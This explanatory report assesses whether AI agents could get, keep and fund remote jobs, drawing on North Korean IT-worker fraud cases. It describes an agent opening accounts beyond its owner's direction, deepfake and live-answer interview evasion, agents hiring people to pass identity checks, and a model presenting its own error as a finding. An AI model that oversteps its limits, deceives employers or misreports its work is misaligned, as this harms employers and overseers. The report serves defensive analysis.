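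Botero suggested that the agent try to get a government job. It needed money to buy a web domain for this, so he gave it a virtual credit card with a small budget and asked it to pay him back. It then began looking for any paid work, including jobs he had not told it to look for. Without his help, it opened a Hotmail account, a LinkedIn profile and a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Botero is "pretty sure" this broke the companies' terms of service. In one week the agent applied for 278 jobs on LinkedIn and Craigslist, and to two start-up accelerators and two hackathons. It also tried to register a company, but could not without a Social Security number. It started a newsletter too, and wrote there about how hard it was to get a job.

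The agent did not pose as a person, and its LinkedIn profile included the words "I am AI". One employer, a company selling menopause supplements, was "definitely interested", according to the same profile, and gave it a trial copywriting assignment. The agent failed, and the hiring manager said the writing "was too AI obvious unfortunately." Axios does not report any live interview.

The experiment shows that an agent can handle the volume of applications. It sent about 40 a day, while the average operative in the Nisos cell sent about 28. The agent also set up accounts and looked for work with only a loose suggestion and a small debt to prompt it.

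Botero's experiment is much weaker evidence about whether an agent could get hired. At the cell's rate of success, 278 applications would have about a one in eight chance of producing an offer, so the lack of one means very little. The lack of replies is more informative, because the cell would have got about 36 interviews from that many applications, while the agent is known to have got one expression of interest. The agent's openness about being an AI probably explains much of the difference, since most employers have no way to hire software. An agent that hid this might have done better, but the experiment doesn't show whether this one would have hidden it. The agent lost the only trial it got because of its writing style, a fault that newer models may not share.

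### What interviews cost a crew

If the interviews in the Nisos cell's log took half an hour each, the cell spent nearly 11,000 hours on them. That is about 140 hours per offer, or three and a half weeks of full-time interviewing. A program can send 2,200 applications with little human effort, but a person has to sit through each interview, and an operative with four personas can still attend only one at a time. Automating interviews would therefore save a crew more hours than automating any other part of getting an offer.

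Using an AI agent for the interviews would save less money than the hours suggest. *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026), by the security company Flare, describes an offer letter that Flare recovered from a computer under North Korean control. The letter offers a part-time "Interview Associate" $500 a month, rising to $2,700 after a placement. If part-time means 80 hours a month, the interviews behind one offer cost about $900. They would cost about $8,500 at $60 an hour, the rate advertised for an interview stand-in on the marketplace where AI agents hire people. The average placement in the big court cases brought in around $50,000, so a crew could afford either.

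Crews find it harder to recruit suitable people than to pay them. The operatives in Flare's documents turned down recruits whose English was too weak. One reported in a single update having contacted more than 50 Iranian developers and chatted with three. Others lost recruits to military service and began asking about it in advance. When a recruit failed an interview, an operative had to watch the recording and coach him. An AI model that speaks fluent English would remove most of these problems and could attend many interviews at once. Easier recruitment seems a stronger reason for a crew to try a synthetic candidate than saving on wages.

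Employers would notice, though, if software let crews attend ten times as many interviews, since the Nisos cell already used up thousands of hours of American interviewers' time. Companies would have good reason to change how they hire, for instance by insisting on meeting finalists in person. An agent's success rate today would then be a poor guide to its success once many agents were applying.

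### Crews that separate talking from working

For now, crews are solving the shortage by recruiting more people. In the records Flare obtained, an operative code-named Sea ran the LinkedIn profile of a fictional American programmer, Jack Long. Sea hired a developer in Iran named Hasan, rewrote Long's résumé to match Hasan's real skills and applied for more than 100 jobs a day in Long's name. Hasan took the calls and solved the coding problems. Flare identified at least 14 such recruits by name, and at least two Iranians received formal offers from US employers.

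Hasan knew how to program, but *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a cell that does not require this of the people it sends to interviews. Hayden McKenzie, a researcher, gained the members' trust and was invited into the cell's two workspaces on Slack, a workplace chat service. The cell is divided into callers, who are picked for their spoken English and attend interviews and client meetings, and developers, who do the technical work. A new caller known as Jasmine had no technical skills and had never sat an interview, but within days she had a persona and an appointment with a client's chief executive. Her colleagues used ChatGPT to write the persona's home address, university and a five-minute introduction timed for the interview. Developers the client had already contracted were to do the work.

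The cell gets clients through MageHire, a US staffing company that offers AI automation and software engineers to start-ups. McKenzie has "high confidence" that MageHire is a front and that its chief executive, a US citizen, is the cell's American facilitator. McKenzie says the chief executive places operatives with clients under false identities, manages client relationships and covers for the operatives when a placement goes wrong. This is McKenzie's assessment, not a court's finding. If it is right, the arrangement probably lets the cell avoid many interviews, because a client that trusts the agency may meet only the one candidate it proposes.

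An AI agent could do the developers' work in this cell while Jasmine kept attending the meetings. The callers' work is harder to automate, but it evidently requires little expertise. The cell can hire someone with a pleasant manner and good English for a few hundred dollars a month, so employers who test mainly for those qualities are unlikely to screen it out.

Crews are also increasingly sending stand-ins to interviews and even to meetings in person, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which eleven governments issued jointly. Employers' own precautions may be one cause. According to 홍 (2026), *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지*, a Korean news article summarising an NBC News investigation, crews had been hiding their faces behind AI filters in video interviews. Some employers began asking candidates to make movements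 that might expose a filter, or to criticise Kim Jong Un, and the crews appear to have turned to foreign stand-ins in response. This counts against the preview view, because crews with access to AI video and years of practice moved towards using real people when the checks got harder.

### Altered faces and prompted answers

Many employers still do not use these checks, and a security specialist has shown how much can get past those that don't. HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real* reports that Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, applied for jobs as two people who did not exist. For the first, Jack Morris, he made a résumé with ChatGPT, a false passport and a new face with free software, all within hours. He then went through two rounds of interviews for a £38,000 sales job at a large IT firm and got an offer.

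A colleague told Moore that anyone could swap a face, and that doing it as a woman would be more impressive. He spent four months preparing Jackie Morris, a fictional Asian woman with a passport, a LinkedIn profile and holiday pictures on Instagram. Software produced her face and voice live from his own. He applied in her name for a fixed-term marketing job paying £30,000. The company had 262 applicants and invited four to interview. The first round was with the company's own AI chatbot. In the video interview that followed, Moore had a second program that listened to the questions and suggested answers in bullet points whenever he was unsure. The interviewer told him she was impressed by how well he knew the subject, and the company offered him the job.

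Moore turned down both offers, so no employer ran its first-day checks on him. He has also reported only his two successes, so his success rate is unknown. Still, he won two offers in about five rounds of interviews, while the Nisos cell logged 285 interviews for each offer. The jobs were different and the cell's count is loose, but the gap is so large that the disguise is unlikely to be the reason operatives miss out on offers. Moore is a fluent English speaker who got on well with his interviewers. AI models are also good at fluent conversation, provided they can respond at the speed of speech.

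The face-swapping software needed Moore in front of the camera. In each frame of video, such a program locates the eyes, mouth and outline of the face and estimates which way the head is turned. A neural network generates another face with the same expression and angle, and the program blends it into the video sent to the call. A voice changer alters the speaker's voice but keeps the words and their timing. Every smile, nod and hesitation still comes from the person. The picture is most likely to break up when something covers part of the face, because the program loses track of the facial points it is following, so the FBI has advised interviewers to ask candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, according to KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes*. More elaborate automated checks use the same weakness.

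Live answer assistance also depends on a person. A program transcribes the interviewer's speech and sends the text to an AI model, often with the résumé and the job advertisement. The candidate then reads the model's reply aloud from the screen. Operatives in the Nisos cell displayed ChatGPT's answers in a transparent overlay on the video window, so that they could read them while seeming to look at the interviewer. They also practised their accents with apps. Paid Americans took some of the interviews instead, while an operative supplied the technical answers through a KVM device.

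Each step in this chain takes time, and an attentive interviewer can notice the delay. In Nisos' *DPRK Remote Worker Fraud*, the company's chief people officer recalls a candidate who paused after each question and looked off to his left for slightly too long. He answered in fragments and filled the gaps with "how do I say". When she asked him to show his past work on screen, he left the call. But she knew before the interview that he was probably an operative, and she thought a hiring team without that knowledge could easily have mistaken his behavior for nerves.

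Some interviewers have had more success asking questions than watching faces. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Nisos asked Joseph how a recent hurricane had affected his home in Florida. There had been no hurricane, but he calmly described some minor wind and rain. Losowsky interviewed a man who said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it felt "freezing" there that day, when it was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. A professional contact of Losowsky's, who had warmly recommended the person named on the résumé, saw a screenshot and confirmed that the interviewee was somebody else.

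These questions work because a person under pressure has no time to look things up. An AI agent with a search tool could check the weather in Morrisville in a second or two and find that no hurricane had struck Florida. The tricks that expose today's operatives may therefore work less well on an agent, at least if it checks a question's premise before answering.

There are also documented cases of operatives themselves using altered video. Okta reported in 2025 that people it strongly suspected of using North Korean personas had been recorded using live deepfake video in interviews. It believes crews use AI-run practice interviews partly to test whether their video disguises work. The governments' July alert lists video that looks manipulated or artificial as a warning sign.

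Nobody knows how often interviewers catch such candidates, because companies cannot report the ones they never detected. A proper test would have interviewers meet real, altered and fully synthetic candidates without knowing which were which, and would also count how many honest candidates they wrongly accused.

### A candidate with nobody behind the face

Without a person in front of the camera, software would have no expressions to copy. It would have to generate every facial movement from the audio and the conversation, including lip movements that match the words, blinks, and a change of expression at a joke. It would also have to keep the face moving while the interviewer spoke, because candidates spend much of an interview listening and a face that goes still during that time soon looks wrong.

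The agent would also have to answer quickly. In the simplest design, one program transcribes the question, an AI model writes the reply, another program speaks it, and a third moves the face to match. Each step adds delay, and a model that reasons for longer to give a better answer adds more. A designer can fill the gap with a few empty words, as the candidate at Nisos did, or have the speech begin before the whole answer is ready, though the first sentence may then commit the agent to a bad answer. The system must also stop when the interviewer interrupts, and distinguish a pause for thought from the end of a question. Interviewers forgive some lag because they are used to poor video connections.

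An agent has to stay consistent across several rounds of interviews. Its face has to match the photograph on the identity document and the face from earlier calls, even if the lighting and angle have changed. It also has to remember what it told each interviewer, which might be easier for an agent than for a crew. The July alert includes signs that several people are operating one account, with different people responding at different times of day. An agent that keeps a transcript of every call would have no shift changes to hide, but it would still need to find the right passage fast enough to answer a question about something it told another interviewer two weeks earlier.

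Technical interviews often include a demonstration, such as writing code while sharing a screen. Agents can already control a computer, so the coding may be the easier part. The agent would also have to explain the code aloud while writing it and change its approach when the interviewer objects, which requires keeping its speech and its code in sync.

None of these problems looks impossible, and separate products already handle parts of each. But there appears to be no documented case of an AI agent passing a live job interview with no person on the candidate's side. Operatives or paid Americans took the Nisos cell's interviews. Recruits in Iran took the interviews that Flare traced, Jasmine was a real person, and Moore was behind both of his personas. Octavius Fabrius never reached an interview. Even the dating-app studio used real people for its live video calls, although it had strong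 commercial reasons to automate them. A synthetic candidate that fooled everyone would leave no public record, so the lack of documented cases doesn't prove that this has never happened, but it does make it unlikely that it happens often.

An agent can get around part of the problem. Some employers use an AI chatbot for the first interview round, and Moore's success there suggests that such a round does little to establish who is answering. A phone screening requires only a voice. Some short contracts depend on a written trial, like the one Octavius Fabrius failed, although the governments' list of warning signs includes refusing to appear on video. An agent could pay somebody to attend the final on-camera interview with a person, as the crews do.

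## Whether an AI agent could do the job well enough to keep it

Some employers were already paying for an AI model's work in 2025 without knowing it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a large number of accounts that North Korean operatives used to get and keep jobs at technology companies. No agent was holding a job, since a person typed each request and passed on the answer, but that person apparently needed to know very little. Later tests measure what agents can do without a person relaying requests and answers. Agents' scores have risen fast, though the tests leave out much of what a remote employee does in a week.

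### Operatives who relied on Claude

Frontend development, or building the part of a website or app that users see, made up 61 percent of the operatives' use of Claude. General programming and scripting made up 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent, and backend work on the servers behind the site 3 percent. Anthropic found that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with the operatives already having jobs.

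The report includes simulated versions of the operatives' requests. One asks how to set up a data-streaming system on a server cluster, which an engineer might reasonably look up. Others ask how to use Outlook and what a colleague meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". Anthropic concluded that these operatives could not write code, fix bugs or send a professional message without help, yet they passed technical interviews and kept full-time engineering jobs.

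If that is right, the employers were judging Claude's work. Reviewers read its code and managers read its explanations, while the operative supplied the account, the face and some idea of what to ask for. This is the best evidence so far that a model's work can be good enough to keep a job, because the employers were paying for it and could have stopped at any time. The schemes may also be able to grow. North Korea used to train its programmers for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could deploy, and Anthropic thinks AI has removed that limit.

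But Anthropic saw only the operatives' requests and did not observe them at their jobs. Its statement that they worked at Fortune 500 companies relies on public reporting. Anthropic also found the accounts through public reporting and tips from partners, so they may not be typical. Many operatives clearly can program, and those who can have less reason to ask a model how to do everything. The engineer whom a multinational rated the most productive member of his team started in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

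The person in the middle also had to decide what to ask, run the code, notice when the page looked wrong, and tell Claude what the manager had said in a meeting. These tasks take little technical skill, so they are easy to overlook, but an agent working alone would have to do all of them.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects without human help. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, including video, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished version. The median project took the professional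 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent gets the brief and the files and must hand in finished work. Three people then judge whether the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. A majority vote decides whether each project passes, with no partial credit, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Across all the agents, evaluators found that 46 percent of submissions were of poor quality, 36 percent had missing parts and 18 percent had corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent.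 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of about half that for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of this rise. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The testers also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tended to rate their own work too highly. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back until it passed or the money ran out. The critic thus did much of what the operatives had done for Claude when they looked at a page and saw that it was wrong.

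The early scores seem to conflict with Anthropic's account of the operatives, who were keeping engineering jobs with Claude's help in the summer of 2025, when the best agent could complete one freelance project in forty. Part of the explanation is that models were already better at web code than at animation or floor plans. The operatives also supplied some of what an agent lacked, and their employers may have accepted worse work than the evaluators did. An agent with a fairly low score on the index might therefore be able to keep some jobs.

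The index is harder than a typical operative's job in some ways and easier in others. It has a lot of design, video and 3D work, and leaves out backend development because evaluators cannot easily judge it in a web browser. It also leaves out most content writing, on the grounds that models can already do much of it. However, the one agent known to have won a trial assignment from an employer failed it on the copywriting, so passing as a human writer may be a separate skill. The index is easier in that it has no open-ended contracts and no projects that require a team, contact with the client, or access to the client's live systems. In the 2025 tests, agents were also instructed not to ask questions, whereas an employee who never asked any would soon build the wrong thing.

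An agent that scores 41 percent could complete a larger share of its assignments on the job, because employers usually send poor work back with comments. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent would complete about 80 percent of projects within three attempts. The real figure would probably be lower, since an agent that lacks a skill tends to fail the same way each time, though a reviewer's comments would help.

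### Software work and open-ended work

Agents do best at software engineering, the work most operatives are hired for. Latent Space, a publication for people who build software with AI, tried GPT-6 Astra on its own practical tasks before the model's release in September 2026 and placed it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". That is the opinion of enthusiasts, but they formed it after using more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic lists a score of 69.9 percent for Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE, which tests agents on software engineering. The model scores 51.4 percent on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows.

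Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether agents could replace its staff. For Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done, and in February 2026 the agents failed all three. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how the group gave six models 11 tasks in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it uses for employees.

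In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They count this as failure because all of the work would have been rejected or sent back for changes if a person had handed it in. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to copy from, Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

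GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake when it ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A manager would notice a cluttered chart at a glance, but could easily believe this result and plan the next month's work around it.

The research group Epoch has already partly automated one job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest, and none met the standard for employees, not even the model that had recently more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index.

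Many employers are less demanding than Epoch, and much office work is more routine than research, but the data company Toloka found earlier in 2026 that the best agent could reliably handle only about half of such work. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* adds that Fable 5 did not close the gap in comprehension, though stronger models have come out since. An agent's chances of keeping a job probably depend less on its general ability than on how the employer assigns work. An agent today could largely do the job of a developer who picks small, well-described tasks from a list, but not the job of one who has to work out what the customer needs.

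### Memory, sudden calls and responsibility

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition excludes dealing with other people. It also excludes most actual jobs, because they involve more than using a computer. A remote job is done almost entirely on a computer, but much of it still involves dealing with people.

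An employee has to remember things for months. A model retains nothing between sessions on its own, so an agent's memory consists of text that its program saves and later shows to the model, such as notes, messages and meeting transcripts. An agent should be good at recalling facts that somebody has written down. The engineer who forgot his persona's birthday lost his job over a date that an agent could have kept in a file. An agent would have more trouble recalling why the team dropped a plan four months ago, especially if nobody recorded the reason or if a search finds the plan but not the decision to drop it. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined engineering problems for days, while some operatives stayed in their jobs for 10 to 18 months.

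Unplanned calls are also difficult because the strongest models are slow, and a colleague on the line expects an answer within seconds. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements in which the model took more than four minutes to begin its output and averaged 45 minutes a task. Anthropic sells a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, but it could still leave the colleague waiting a minute and a half.

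A faster, weaker model could handle the conversation and pass hard questions to a slower, stronger one. Colleagues would accept the delay most of the time, because people also promise to check something and reply later. They would not accept it during an outage, when everyone is on the call and wants to know what the new engineer changed. The agent would also need a face and voice that convince colleagues who might see it every week, instead of once or twice in an interview.

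An employee also has to answer for past work, because their code stays in use and can break later, whereas a freelance project ends when the client accepts it. If an agent had given its employer GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding, a colleague might ask weeks later why nobody could reproduce it. The agent would have to trace the error, admit it and work differently afterwards. Neither the Remote Labor Index nor Epoch's tests follow an agent long enough to show whether it would.

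A crew can avoid most of these problems by keeping a person on the job, like the callers in Jasmine's cell. In secret delegation, the person who was hired answers calls, remembers office politics and takes the blame. As agents improve, that person can hand them whole assignments instead of asking for help line by line.

### Weak work and several jobs at once

An AI agent may be able to keep a job despite doing it poorly if the employer is slow to notice. The man who held three jobs at one company under different names presumably did not do a full week's work in each, but the company believed he was three different employees.

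AI should make it easier for one operative to hold several jobs at once. Anthropic thinks each operative can now probably hold several jobs that would have been impossible to combine without AI, but it doesn't say how many. Microsoft has seen operatives use AI to write to colleagues consistently under several false identities, which helps with one practical difficulty of working as more than one person.

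The court cases suggest how long a mediocre worker might keep a job. If the average placement was full-time and paid roughly what Nike paid, many lasted months, though members of the Nisos cell lost some jobs within days. These figures don't show how often poor work was the reason, since some companies dismissed operatives after a security alert. An agent that lasted even three months would earn its operators a good deal of money, and someone who wanted only the company's data would need far less time.

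Managers also have a harder task than the evaluators of the Remote Labor Index, who took about 11 minutes on average to reach a verdict and had a professional's finished version for comparison. A busy manager who doesn't open the files can mistake bad work for good. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for people. The center attributes the difference to the judge's weakness at operating the professional software needed to inspect the work.

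An agent's failures may not look like those of a weak employee. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding that would take a person hours, but could not do some things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game. A manager can easily explain a new hire who is slow or careless, but would find it much harder to explain one who never seems to sleep, or who writes a week's code overnight and then cannot say whether a button feels sluggish.

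The cost of running the agent is unlikely to stop a crew. O'Shei gives an average of $26.54 per benchmark task for Fable 5.2. Eight such tasks every working day would cost about $4,500 a month, less than a third of what Nike was paying, and cheaper models could do the easy ones. Meetings would be a tighter limit. If each job had eight hours of meetings a week, five jobs would fill a person's working week, even if no meetings clashed. A crew could hire more callers, but an individual who secretly delegates the work would run out of time.

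A manager who is unhappy with a remote employee's work will also usually ask for a call, ask to watch them work on a shared screen, and check in more often. A person can sit through that and keep drawing a salary for a while, but an AI agent with no person to take the calls would face more live conversation just when its work had started to raise doubts.

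## Whether an AI agent could obtain papers, a bank account and human help

A US company that hires a remote employee has to put somebody's details on its forms, pay wages into an account and ship a laptop to an address. An AI agent can fill in the forms, but it needs a person whose name can go on them. The court cases suggest that such people are not very hard to find and cost little. It is less clear whether an agent could keep them working for it without a human organiser.

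### What a job requires besides the work

| What the employer needs | What an agent lacks | Who supplied it to operatives |
|---|---|---|
| A name that passes a background check | A birth record, schooling, a work history | Identity thieves, brokers and lenders |
| A tax number and proof of the right to work | Citizenship or a visa | The same people, with facilitators handling the forms |
| A bank account for wages | Legal standing to be the account holder | Facilitators, in their own names or through shell companies |
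| An address for the laptop | A home | Laptop farms |
| Someone to attend in person | A body | Facilitators and look-alikes |

One person can supply everything in the table. In November 2025, Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Paul Travis pleaded guilty in a federal court in Georgia to lending their identities to IT workers abroad. According to the Justice Department, they also kept the employers' laptops at home and installed remote access software on them, and Travis and Salazar went to drug tests for the workers. Since they had lent their own names, their identity cards presumably matched the clinic's paperwork. Travis was on active duty in the US Army at the time.

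An agent that found one such person would have most of what it needs. Secret delegation is even easier, because the hired person already has papers and a bank account, and only the agent has to stay hidden.

### Companies run by agents

A client can also pay a company for the work instead of hiring an employee, and US businesses do not have to complete a Form I-9 for independent contractors. Some operatives gained access this way. Erick Ntekereze Prince, who also pleaded guilty in November 2025, used his company Taggcar to supply "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false identities. An AI agent might try to set up its own company.

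Octavius Fabrius, the agent that applied for 278 jobs, found that it needed a Social Security number and asked its owner, Dan Botero, for his. Axios reports that he declined, and the attempt went no further.

The obstacle was probably the employer identification number, the tax number that the IRS gives a new company and banks usually ask for. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* explains that the applicant must name a "responsible party", who controls the company and its money, and give that party's own taxpayer number. The responsible party must be a person unless the applicant is a government body. A nominee with little or no control over the company's assets cannot apply, which would rule out a stranger whom an agent paid to sign the form but gave no say over the money.

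In May 2026 the developer Justice Conder claimed that his agent was the first to form its own corporation autonomously. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* describes the agent, Manfred, which came out of the ClawBank project. A post in Manfred's name mentions a tax number and an insured bank account. Under the IRS rule, the application for the tax number must have included somebody's personal number. Manfred may have got further than Octavius Fabrius only because a person agreed to provide one.

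Companies now sell this kind of help. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announces a service from the business banking company Meow. In one conversation, an agent takes its user through forming a company in any US state, opening an account, issuing a card and sending the first invoice. The user can give every agent its own company. By default the agent cannot move money on its own, and the user sets daily caps and limits for each transaction. The announcement is marketing, but it makes clear that the software handles the forms and a person remains the customer. A facilitator with a service like this could quickly set up many more shell companies than the three in the Wang case, so a contractor's registered company and business account should count for less than they used to.

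Delaware may go further by creating the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe it in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the project with the state. An AIC could own property, take on obligations, and sue and be sued. Its single member, either a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded, and it could operate only inside a supervised trial that ends after 30 months. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) explains that this was still a proposed law on 19 November. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's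 governor in October asking for documents about the plan.

An AIC would be of little use to an agent that wanted a job under a false name, because the AIC would have to tell everyone it dealt with that it was an authorised test entity. It would also have to keep a log of its activities, and officials could suspend it. An AIC would suit an agent that sells its work openly.

AI agents are hard to hold responsible unless they are tied to an owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AI systems have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge or vanish, so a victim may be unable to tell which one did the harm. They propose an "A-corp", a company that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. Only actions carrying the company's digital certificate would count as the company's. If businesses came to expect such a certificate, they could use it to distinguish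 honest agents from those without an owner. This would not catch an agent posing as a person, because no one would ask it for a certificate.

Agents can make some payments without a bank. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes agents that control their own digital wallets and pay for online services without anyone approving each payment. An agent could use such a wallet to rent servers and pay helpers. But most employers pay wages into a bank account in the employee's name, so drawing a salary without a bank is harder than spending money without one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm finds out who owns or operates an agent, which accounts it may use and how to revoke its authority. These checks, too, would mainly catch problems with agents that disclose that they are agents.

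### Tests of agents on identity checks

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models could get accounts and money without human help. Its RepliBench, published in 2025, consists of 20 evaluations of the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. One is a simple version of the "know your customer" check, which banks use to confirm a new customer's identity.

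The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested seven leading models. The models failed the identity check completely, which suggested that they would have serious trouble using ordinary financial services "without human enablers". They did far better at tasks that did not require proof of identity, such as renting computers from a cloud provider or sending cryptocurrency. They also had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass.

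The UK AI Security Institute expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because image generators had got better since it ran the tests. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. On these, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60 percent. They were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, but the combined figure doesn't show how they did on the identity check alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the complete failure of 2025 may no longer hold.

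However, the institute describes its tasks as simplified and warns that success on them may not carry over to real conditions. A success rate of one in ten would also be less useful with real banks, because a bank can become suspicious after the first few failures, although an agent could spread its attempts over many banks. An account in an invented name is also not enough for a salaried job, because the employer reports wages to the tax authorities under a Social Security number. Even a convincing picture of an identity card doesn't create a real number with a matching name, so an agent would probably have to use a real person's identity, as operatives do.

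### A marketplace where agents hire people

An agent that cannot pass a check itself might pay a person to do it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, studies RentAHuman, the marketplace where a client advertised for an interview stand-in. The site opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks.

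On 20 February the researchers downloaded the 303 tasks then on public view. Of these, 99 had come through programmatic channels, which let software post a task directly, and 204 through the ordinary web page. The two researchers independently labelled every task, first deciding whether it raised a security concern and then what kind of abuse it involved. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 on the first question and 0.81 on the second, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

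They found six classes of abuse. Twelve tasks involved reconnaissance or checking facts about a place or person, eight creating accounts for fraud, five manipulating social media, five abusing referral bonuses, four impersonation, and one getting past a login code. These add up to 35, but the paper later gives a total of 51 abusive tasks, so between a tenth and a sixth of the tasks on the site were abusive.

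The referral tasks offered people only $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to register on financial platforms and complete the identity check. Another client offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Failing an identity check might therefore matter less for an agent than RepliBench suggests.

The four impersonation tasks, which offered a median of $60 an hour, come closest to employment fraud. One was the advertisement for an interview stand-in, which would have paid $1,800 in all, but it came through the web page, as an advertisement from a person would. One passage in the paper places all four tasks in that channel, while another places impersonation tasks in both channels. Either way, the four tasks are weak evidence that agents are hiring stand-ins.

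A programmatic post also doesn't prove that an autonomous agent wrote it, because a person can use the same channel. Some of the accounts look automated. One posted 20 tasks under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between tasks. Another system posted a request for people to phone a public library and send the library's opening hours to an address that only software on the poster's own machine would read. A human-written script could have done all of this, though Mehta and Deshkumar think autonomous operation is plausible in some cases.

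Tasks drew a median of 29 applications each, but clients had filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. The site was only two weeks old at the time, so the way people use it may have changed.

The researchers also tried seven simple screening rules, such as searching for requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. Together the rules flagged 52 tasks, of which 51 were abusive and one was harmless. This result overstates how well the rules work, and a fair test would need new tasks, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and tried them on the same 303. When the rules flagged two borderline tasks, the researchers also re-examined both and counted them as abusive.

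The rules were also best at catching bulk abuse. The rule that flagged the most tasks, 35, looked for those offering many places at a low price, while the rule for confidentiality and impersonation flagged two. A client seeking a single well-paid stand-in would not trigger the first rule and could avoid the second by rewording the advertisement. Even so, RentAHuman appeared to have no screening, and rules like these would have cost it almost nothing.

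### What human help costs

Facilitators have worked for a small part of the money they helped to bring in. The share is easy to calculate in four cases.

| Case | Paid to facilitators | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | nearly $700,000 | more than $5 million | about 14% |
| Prince | more than $89,000 | more than $943,000 | about 9% |
| Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis | about $59,000 | about $1.28 million | about 5% |
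| Chapman | $176,850 | $17.1 million | about 1% |
| All four | about $1.03 million | about $24.3 million | about 4% |

Christina Chapman's fee works out to about $570 for each of the 309 US businesses involved. Travis received $51,397, Salazar $4,500 and Phagnasay $3,450. In the Wang case, the Justice Department says the two men sentenced in April 2026 were paid $600,000. That leaves less than $100,000 for the other four facilitators, an average of under $25,000 each.

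Help costs somewhat more than the table shows. The table leaves out payments to identity brokers, freelancers and interview stand-ins, and its second row covers only Prince's earnings, although prosecutors charged two other people over the same scheme.

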